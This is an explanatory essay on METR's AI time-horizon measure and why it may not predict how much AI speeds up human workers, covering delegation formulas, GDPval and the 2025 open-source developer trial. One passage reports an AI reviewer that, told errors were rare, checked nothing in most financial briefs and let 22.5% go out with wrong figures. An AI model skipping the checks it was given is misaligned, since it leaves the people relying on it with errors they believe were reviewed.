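# Why autonomous task horizons may not predict how much AI speeds up human workers

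## What a time horizon measures and what a speedup measures

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025, and journalists, investors and campaigners have since cited its chart of time horizons as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. The time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it now doubles faster.

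Speedup is the time people spend on a piece of work without AI divided by the time they spend on it with AI, so a speedup of 1.0 means AI has no effect and 2.0 means it halves the time. METR calls this "uplift".

When people delegate a task to an AI, the time they save is reduced by the time they spend specifying the task, waiting, checking and repairing the result, and sometimes taking over. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools than without them, while time horizons were rising steeply. Yet forecasters often treat growth in the time horizon as a guide to future speedup. They reason that if an AI can complete a week-long task, people who work with it should finish their own week's work much faster, and that AI companies should speed up most because so much of their work is software. Forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI speeds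 up its own development, rely on this inference.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts from a suite of tasks. The one it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from looking up a fact to jobs that take more than a day. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures the time each task takes. Several engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four attempts in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt). For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because too few people succeeded or no valid timing exists.

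AI systems then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions, usually six times each. For each system METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$, and $\alpha$ reflects how capable the AI is. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by $\beta$ each time $t$ doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is $h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

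This calculation does not include the AI's own running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for ten hours.

An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again will fix few of the failures, but a person who learns which tasks it can do may get much more than 50% reliability by choosing what to delegate.

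The people METR times are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so AI has less time to save them.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives four successes in five. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, which gives

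$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of ten hours and $\beta$ is 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then about two hours, and its 98% horizon is less than seven minutes. The horizon shrinks this much because success declines gradually as tasks double in length, so even raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires tasks that are more than two doublings shorter.

That last number should carry little weight, because nobody has the data to check it. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time horizon paper, estimated in a January 2026 METR note that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. He also warned against treating the 80% horizon as separate evidence. The curve has only two parameters, so improving on very hard tasks can tilt it and lower an AI's 80% horizon.

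The size of the 80% figures is also disputed. Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that they are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR (2026) checked its own modelling assumptions that March and suggested an increase of perhaps 20%, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, which is easy to forget when looking at the chart. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's own data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall and was the same for every system. Their fuller model also gave each task its own difficulty. They then compared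 how well METR's model and theirs predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and theirs scored better on all 12 measures.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks in METR's suite were barely harder for AIs than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

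Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the historical exponential growth, and their correction mostly affects GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their result matters more for extrapolation. The tasks stop at about 30 hours, and there is no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty levels off over some range of longer tasks, horizons would jump without much change in ability, and if it rises steeply, horizons would barely grow despite real progress.

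Other reanalyses also support the past growth rate much more strongly than the horizon lengths or the forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

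### The measure after November 2026

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best systems reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

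*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents results from an enlarged suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that time horizons are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier seven-month doubling time. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a work week" is a rough figure.

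The same update has weaker results on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. On evaluation design, METR rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. But METR has few such tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

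Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the difference. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from this method, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can check immediately whether code passes a test, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and people may disagree even then. METR's original suite is scored automatically, so it consists of the kind of task on which this training works best.

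Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the difference is large in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. An AI with a 40-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from the example above would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is loose because the models may differ and researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could do, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 90% and 46%.

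Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a far larger gap at 80% reliability, with horizons extrapolated from METR's data 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He inferred the longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from a different capability index, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion.

### Why a long horizon does not settle what people can delegate

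Kwa's January note remains the clearest list of conclusions that time horizons cannot support, though he stands by the core result. He cautions that the estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also cautions that horizons depend on the type of task. Horizons in mathematics resemble those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight.

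His main warning is that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks under X hours. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. A programmer can use an agent that fails half the time if failures are obvious within seconds, but the same agent is useless for a calculation that someone would have to redo in full to check. Whether the agent is useful depends on verification time, the human time spent finding out whether its output is right and good enough to use. The time horizon does not include this.

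Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. Kwa argues that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. For example, an engineer who steps in ten times a week for 15 minutes each time spends two and a half hours on oversight. If a better model needs her only five times, but each failure is buried in a day's worth of unfamiliar code and takes 30 minutes to untangle, she still spends two and a half hours. She may well get more done, though, because the agent now takes on bigger jobs.

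Very long time horizons are hard to interpret. All of METR's longest tasks at the time of Kwa's note were self-contained, whereas people who work on something for months talk to colleagues and managers throughout. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without any. We can't tell from the tasks, and this makes forecasting harder. In one model he cites, changing only the assumed shape of future horizon growth moves a key date between 2028 and 2050.

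Cotra, who works at METR, draws a broader conclusion from the same difficulty. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a year-long one nearly always should. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. In that case, work could speed up abruptly after a long period in which rising horizons seemed to change little.

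### Speedup, value gain and R&D speedup

Kwa wrote that converting a horizon into a speedup would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when an AI with a given horizon helps them with a task of a given length. The speedup is the time the task would take without AI divided by the total of those times. Suppose a data analysis takes six hours by hand. With AI, the analyst spends half an hour writing instructions, half an hour waiting with nothing else to do, two hours checking the output and an hour fixing it. The total is four hours, so the speedup is 1.5, even if the agent produced its draft in ten minutes.

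Value gain is how much more valuable a worker's total output becomes with AI, and it can differ greatly from the speedup on any one task. Suppose a developer spends half an hour with an agent building a dashboard that would have taken her ten hours alone, a speedup of 20. She would never have built it without AI, and it is worth about as much to her employer as one hour of her normal work. If she spends the other 7.5 hours of her day on normal work, she produces 8.5 hours' worth of value in eight hours, a gain of about 6%. Value gain can also exceed speedup, for example when a writer takes as long as before but produces something better.

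R&D speedup is how much faster a whole research programme advances, and it depends on computing power as well as labour. A project might need three weeks of human work followed by three weeks of training runs on a fixed stock of chips. If AI makes the human part three times faster, the project shrinks from six weeks to four, so the speedup is 3 for the researchers but 1.5 for the programme. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates three effects: better models add research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Each effect can be strong or weak independently of the others.

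The most prominent estimate so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that computing power must hold research back, but not the possibility that it will do so later. The estimate measures the pace of the company's progress, so it does not show that any given employee finishes a task in half the time.

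### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made an argument in 1967 about the limits of parallel computers that applies to any job with several parts. Amdahl's law is the rule that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. If a part takes up a fraction $p$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times faster, the speedup of the whole job is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

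If coding fills 40% of an engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole week's work goes 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67, because meetings, design decisions and reviews would take as long as before. The research project above follows the same formula, with $p = 1/2$ and $s = 3$.

The law allows large speedups. If AI can take over 90% of the work instead of 40%, the ceiling rises from 1.67 to 10. Longer horizons could raise the ceiling this way by moving more of the job into the part that AI accelerates. But $s$ must account for all the human time that the accelerated part still requires. If checking a piece of work takes a quarter as long as doing it would have, $s$ cannot exceed 4, however long the AI's horizon grows.

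Growth in time horizons predicts growth in speedup only if METR's test tasks resemble people's everyday work closely enough that an AI with a longer horizon can do more of that work. The time people spend specifying, checking and repairing the work must also grow more slowly than the work itself, and the tasks people still do alone must not expand to fill the time they save. In a research programme, computing power must also keep up with the added labour.

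## A worked example: from a time horizon to hours saved

A short formula shows how the time spent delegating a task combines with an AI's time horizon. The example uses illustrative round numbers because nobody has yet measured all the inputs for the same people doing the same work.

Suppose a task would take a worker $L$ hours by hand. She spends $s$ hours writing instructions for an AI and then checks what it produces, which takes a fraction $v$ of $L$. If the AI has succeeded, which happens with probability $p$, she is done. If it has failed, she throws the result away and does the whole task herself. Her expected time is

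$$T = s + vL + (1-p)L$$

and her speedup is $L/T$. (The letters $p$ and $s$ had other meanings in Amdahl's law.) The chance of success follows METR's curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (L/H)^b}$$

Here $H$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ controls how fast success declines as tasks get longer. In the earlier notation, $b = \beta / \ln 2$.

The example task takes two hours and needs 12 minutes of instructions ($s = 0.2$). Checking takes a fifth as long as the task ($v = 0.2$), and $b = 0.7$. The last column assumes that tasks like this filled half of her week before AI and that AI doesn't speed up the other half.

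| 50% horizon | Chance of success | Human time with AI | Speedup on the task | Speedup of the whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 1.60 hours | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 8 hours | 73% | 1.15 hours | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| 32 hours | 87% | 0.85 hours | 2.35 | 1.40 |
| 64 hours | 92% | 0.76 hours | 2.62 | 1.45 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.60 hours | 3.33 | 1.54 |

The horizon grows 32-fold between the first row and the fourth, while the speedup on the task roughly doubles. She spends an average of an hour per task redoing failures at a two-hour horizon and about ten minutes at 64 hours, so further progress can save her little more time. She spends 36 minutes on instructions and checking at every horizon, which limits the speedup to 3.33.

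A different slope $b$ would change the middle of the table but not the ceiling. The forum commenter tdko gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which, with its 50% horizon, implies a $b$ of about 0.8. METR has also found that its fitted curves tend to be too shallow. With $b$ at 0.8, the speedup at a 64-hour horizon would be 2.79 instead of 2.62.

### How realistic the numbers are

The closest published calculation is in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations and modelled an expert who reviews the AI's draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. The formula is the one above, with the model's running time in place of $s$. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and reviewing a draft took 109, so $v$ was about 0.27. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its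 drafts to the experts' work only 39% of the time. The resulting speedup was 1.12.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that even a perfect model that answered instantly could not speed up this workflow by more than a factor of 404/109, or about 3.7, unless reviewing became faster. This limit is close to the ceiling in the table.

The review time may be too high because it comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, and someone who had set the task would probably check the result faster. But the calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions. GDPval's prompts contain all the context a model needs, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. A worker who saves time on $s$ may therefore lose it again through a lower $p$.

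### When delegating saves time

Delegating pays if $T$ is less than $L$, which means

$$p > v + \frac{s}{L}$$

Delegating the two-hour task saves time only if the AI succeeds more than 30% of the time. With $b = 0.7$, the AI reaches that rate at a horizon of 36 minutes, so delegating starts to help well before the horizon reaches two hours. Delegating never helps with tasks of 15 minutes or less, because giving instructions and checking the result take at least as long as doing the work.

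The GDPval results fit this condition. Using a model there saves time only if its success rate is above about 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed experts down, with a speedup of 0.87. The later o4-mini won 29% and would have sped them up slightly, with a speedup of 1.02.

People differ in how well they can check an AI's work, so the same AI can help one worker and slow down another. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled workers who choose how much to delegate and how hard to check. Near certain thresholds in the model, a tiny difference in checking ability leads to very different behaviour. Some workers also delegate more and check less than is good for their employer, even though their choices are rational for them.

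### Longer tasks and the cost of checking them

The table keeps the task at two hours while the horizon grows, but in practice people hand over longer tasks as AI improves. Suppose the worker always delegates tasks exactly as long as the horizon. The AI then fails half the time however capable it becomes, and her time is $s + 0.7L$. Her speedup never passes 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Raising the horizon from two hours to 64 increases it only from 1.25 to 1.42.

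She would do better with much shorter tasks. If checking takes time in proportion to the work, the best task length in this example is about an hour and a half at an eight-hour horizon and about three hours at a 64-hour horizon.

The speedup depends heavily on whether checking time grows in proportion to task length. Take a 20-hour task and a tenfold rise in the horizon, from 64 hours to 640. If checking is proportional, it takes four hours, and the speedup rises from 1.9 to 3.4, with a ceiling of 4.8. If checking takes 0.3 hours however long the task is, the speedup rises from 3.0 to 9.4, with a ceiling of 40.

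The time a person spends checking can stay nearly the same for longer tasks when a computer does most of the checking. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to rewrite a program in another language can run the old program's tests on the new one, and a mathematician can have software check a formal proof. But someone who delegates a market analysis has to read it, and a longer analysis takes longer to read and has more claims to verify. Tests catch only errors in the behavior they cover, so code that passes them may still need human review.

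Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort normally grows in proportion to task size. In this model, people specify, verify, correct and divide up the work, and the effort each of these takes grows with the task as long as a fixed share of the task's decisions depends on the person's own judgment. Better AI reduces the human time per unit of work, but a task twice as long still takes about twice the human effort. Effort stops growing with task size only when the AI can handle everything, and that change is abrupt.

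Liang acknowledges that this result largely follows from the assumptions. It may not hold if one high-level instruction settles many smaller decisions, or if an AI learns what the person wants as it works. But the model also suggests that the example above is optimistic in allowing only 12 minutes of instructions for a 20-hour task. Even when automatic tests can check the work, someone still has to decide what counts as correct. If instructions take 5% of the task's length, or one hour, the speedup with fixed checking falls from 9.4 to 6.8.

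### Retries and partly useful failures

The formula covers only one attempt by the AI. If attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise the speedup at a two-hour horizon from 1.25 to 1.54. But each attempt needs checking, so another is worthwhile only if its chance of success is higher than $v$.

Attempts at a task near an AI's horizon may not be independent, because many of the tasks it fails once are ones it always fails. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the one-third of tasks where METR found mixed results, a second attempt after one failure has only a one in six chance of working, and making that attempt lowers the speedup slightly, to 1.22. GDPval's calculation does treat attempts as independent, and there unlimited retries raise GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.39 but cut GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46.

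Retries are more useful when an automatic test rejects bad attempts, or when the worker can see what went wrong and improve her instructions. They also cost money, which the formula doesn't include. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

It is too pessimistic to assume that every failed attempt is thrown away, since a flawed draft is often worth fixing. If repairs take half as long as starting again, the speedup rises from 1.25 to 1.82 at a two-hour horizon, but only from 2.62 to 2.94 at a 64-hour horizon. Repairing failed attempts therefore makes AI more useful and makes the speedup depend less on the horizon.

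Lijo shows that GPT-5's speedup on GDPval could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. Other experts who re-examined the drafts that had lost to a human's work rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only those, the speedup would be about 2.2. Kwa warned in his January note for METR that repairs could get slower as AI improves, if its failures become more complicated.

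### Errors that nobody catches

The example so far assumes that the worker's checks catch every failure. Lijo instead treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent but never reaches 100%. A sensible worker then stops when the errors that another minute of checking would prevent are no longer worth that minute.

In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. While the error rate stays above that threshold, an AI that makes a tenth as many errors saves the worker only 11.5 minutes of checking per task. Once the rate falls below it, she can stop checking. This suggests that $v$ should fall slowly as AI improves and then drop to zero. But to be 95% confident that an AI's error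 rate was below the threshold, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

People who stop too early look faster than they are. In one experiment that Lijo reanalyses, consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers had picked because the model handled it badly. Those who also got an overview of prompting took 26 minutes on average, while those without AI took 38, but only 60% of the first group got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of the second. Using AI saved time overall only if fixing a wrong answer later would take less than about 47 minutes.

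Having a second AI do the checking saves human time but does not remove the problem. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs went out with an error.

Employers may accept such errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking stays expensive, companies will use unverified work instead of slowing down. Measured speedups would then rise because people check less, but the errors would cause harm later or to someone else.

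### Waiting time and new kinds of work

The formula also assumes that the worker does something equally useful while the AI runs. If the agent takes 24 minutes to do the two-hour task and she waits for it, her speedup at a 64-hour horizon falls from 2.62 to 1.72. Many developers don't wait, however. METR (2026) reported that some participants in its follow-up study had trouble recording their time because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy.

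Some people run several agents at once. METR (2026) studied 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It estimated how long the work would have taken an engineer without AI and divided this by the time the staff spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5.

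These ratios probably overstate the value gain, partly because staff used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, such work made up 3.5 of 8 code changes and about 47% of the estimated time. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", by analogy with buying a luxury car only because it has become cheap.

In a May note, METR (2026) showed how much the measured speedup depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose an engineer spends her day writing four documents and four pieces of code, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time for code, so she writes four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in the value of her work lies between the two. If AI instead makes writing code five times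 faster, the two speedups can be as far apart as 1.67 and 3.

The same issue affects the last column of the table, which assumes that the worker keeps the same mix of tasks. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that this assumption gives the lowest possible gain for someone who divides her time well. At a 64-hour horizon, her output could grow by a factor of anywhere from 1.45, if she still needs the old mix, to 2.62, if the work she delegates can replace everything else she does. Most jobs are somewhere in between, because meetings and decisions are hard to replace with more code, but people do move towards work that has become faster to do.

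### The case that long horizons must save labour

There is a strong argument that none of this can hold speedups down for long. Suppose AI systems outperform people on a wide range of tasks, including ones that take weeks, with little human help. People should then need perhaps a tenth of the labour for such work. It would then be strange if research were still not largely automated, and an unrepresentative benchmark becomes a less plausible explanation as the range of tasks widens.

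In the formula, a longer horizon removes the time spent redoing failures, $(1-p)L$, so the argument depends on the time spent checking, $vL$. For human time to fall to a tenth of $L$, $v$, $s/L$ and $1-p$ must add up to no more than 0.1. If $v$ stays at 0.2, no horizon is long enough. If checking takes a fixed 0.3 hours, a 20-hour task reaches a tenfold speedup at a horizon of about 720 hours, or a little over four months of full-time work. Reaching that from a one-week horizon would take just over four doublings, or about 15 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

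Checking may well come to take less time. An AI that can do longer tasks can probably also write better tests and give clearer evidence for its results, and people need to check less as errors become rare. But the horizon must also hold for the worker's own tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which by the formula implies a horizon of only about 2.4 hours on that work. The hours saved also depend on the share of work that people can delegate. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

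Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If he is right, the half-week example is too pessimistic for Anthropic, because it caps the speedup at 1.54. With the same checking time per task and the same mix of work, researchers would have to delegate more than 70% of what they used to do to double their output, even if the AI never failed. Faster checking or a shift towards work that AI does well could also explain the gain, so a doubling alone does not show that $v$ has fallen. A tenfold speedup on long tasks that people would have done anyway would show it, because the speedup can never reach 5 when $v = 0.2$.

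## The early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers

In early 2025, METR timed 16 software developers on 246 tasks from their own work, with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a speedup factor of 0.84.

The developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Most earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but they used artificial tasks or measured output by things like lines of code,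 which can grow without anyone getting more done.

### How METR ran the trial

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. If so, the developer could use any tool or none. Otherwise the developer could not use any generative AI, including AI autocomplete. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could look faster by using AI to split the same work into more pieces.

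METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It also gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and a half-hour training call on how to use it. They mostly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long they actively worked on each task. The reported time included any changes they made after another developer reviewed the result, such as fixing sloppy work, but not the time spent waiting for the review.

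By the developers' own forecasts, the 136 tasks with AI were slightly harder than the 110 without it. A plain comparison of averages therefore exaggerates the slowdown, at 34%. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

$$\log T = a + cA + d\log F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the forecast time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. For tasks with the same forecast, $e^c$ is the ratio of time with AI to time without it. The estimated ratio was 1.19, or 19% more time with AI. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time.

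### Felt speed and measured speed

Almost everyone had expected the opposite result.

| | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

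The experts knew how the trial worked, and METR offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. The developers had just spent weeks doing the tasks and still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

The developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, but their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

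Domenic Denicola, who took part as the maintainer of jsdom, a project that imitates a web browser, found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI. Getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he doesn't think it was faster. When he reread his notes, he saw how much time had gone into the agent's missteps. Developers may value AI for making work easier or less boring even if it saves no time, and 69% of those in the trial kept using Cursor afterward.

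This gap is a problem for anyone who measures AI's effect by asking people about it. Becker (2025) notes in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* that researchers sometimes propose estimating how much AI accelerates research by asking developers or scientists how much faster it makes them. In this trial, such a survey would have shown a speedup when AI had slowed the developers down.

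### What a time horizon would have predicted

In March 2025 METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The trial's tasks took two hours on average. With the slope from the worked example ($b = 0.7$), a model with that horizon would succeed at about 38% of two-hour tasks. That is above the 30% at which delegation starts to save time in the example, and the predicted speedup is 1.08. At the time, horizon estimates could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, as METR (2026) acknowledges, so the predicted speedup could be anywhere from 0.97 (almost no effect) to 1.25 (a modest gain).

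A task that takes a maintainer two hours would count as longer on METR's scale, because METR times people who are new to the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, chrisg777's notes on METR's original horizon paper, reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on tasks from METR's own code. If the same ratio held in the trial, a maintainer's two-hour task would count as 10 to 36 hours. The model's chance of success would then be between 16% and 7%, and the speedup would be between 0.88 and 0.82, a range that includes the measured 0.84.

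The close match is partly luck. The ratio comes from different code, and the developers usually worked alongside the AI instead of handing it a whole task and waiting for the result. Still, the calculation suggests that the maintainers' knowledge of their code is enough to turn a predicted speedup into a slowdown.

### Where the time went

METR had programmers watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, Becker and colleagues analysed 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while the AI was working.

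Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks with AI, and waiting took about 4%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. In the worked example, checking such a task takes 20 minutes. Using 11 minutes instead changes the formula's range for maintainers to 0.96 to 0.88, which is still a slowdown. The percentages are approximate because METR labelled shorter recordings first.

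Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When they rejected one, they lost the time they had spent reading and testing it, and either tried another prompt or gave up. One developer wasted at least an hour on a problem before undoing all the AI's changes and solving it himself. Three quarters of the developers read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% often had to make major changes to it.

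Denicola's account shows how this happened on one project, where he asked the agent to write many similar tests and it kept ignoring conventions visible in the neighbouring files. He improved his prompt until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, but then the agent would go wrong in some bizarre way and he had to start a new session. He expected the task to take an hour, but it took 4 hours 20 minutes. He cautions against reading much into single tasks, because his estimates were off in both directions with and without AI.

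### Why AI slowed these developers down

The developers were free to ignore AI, so it should not have slowed them down unless they overestimated how much it helped. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this over-optimism. They found evidence against six, and the other ten were unclear. They warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups of tasks reliably, so the evidence for any single cause is only suggestive.

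AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those for which they needed little documentation. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, explains that an expert may already know the solution and only have to type it in, so explaining it to an AI would add work. AI was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time thought he would have needed three more hours without AI.

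The size of the projects also seems to have mattered. Developers described agents that edited unrelated parts of a file, or introduced as many errors as they fixed when a change affected a lot of code. Much of what a maintainer knows also isn't written down. One developer gave the example of a line that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The model lacked this information, and he found such things hard to put in a prompt.

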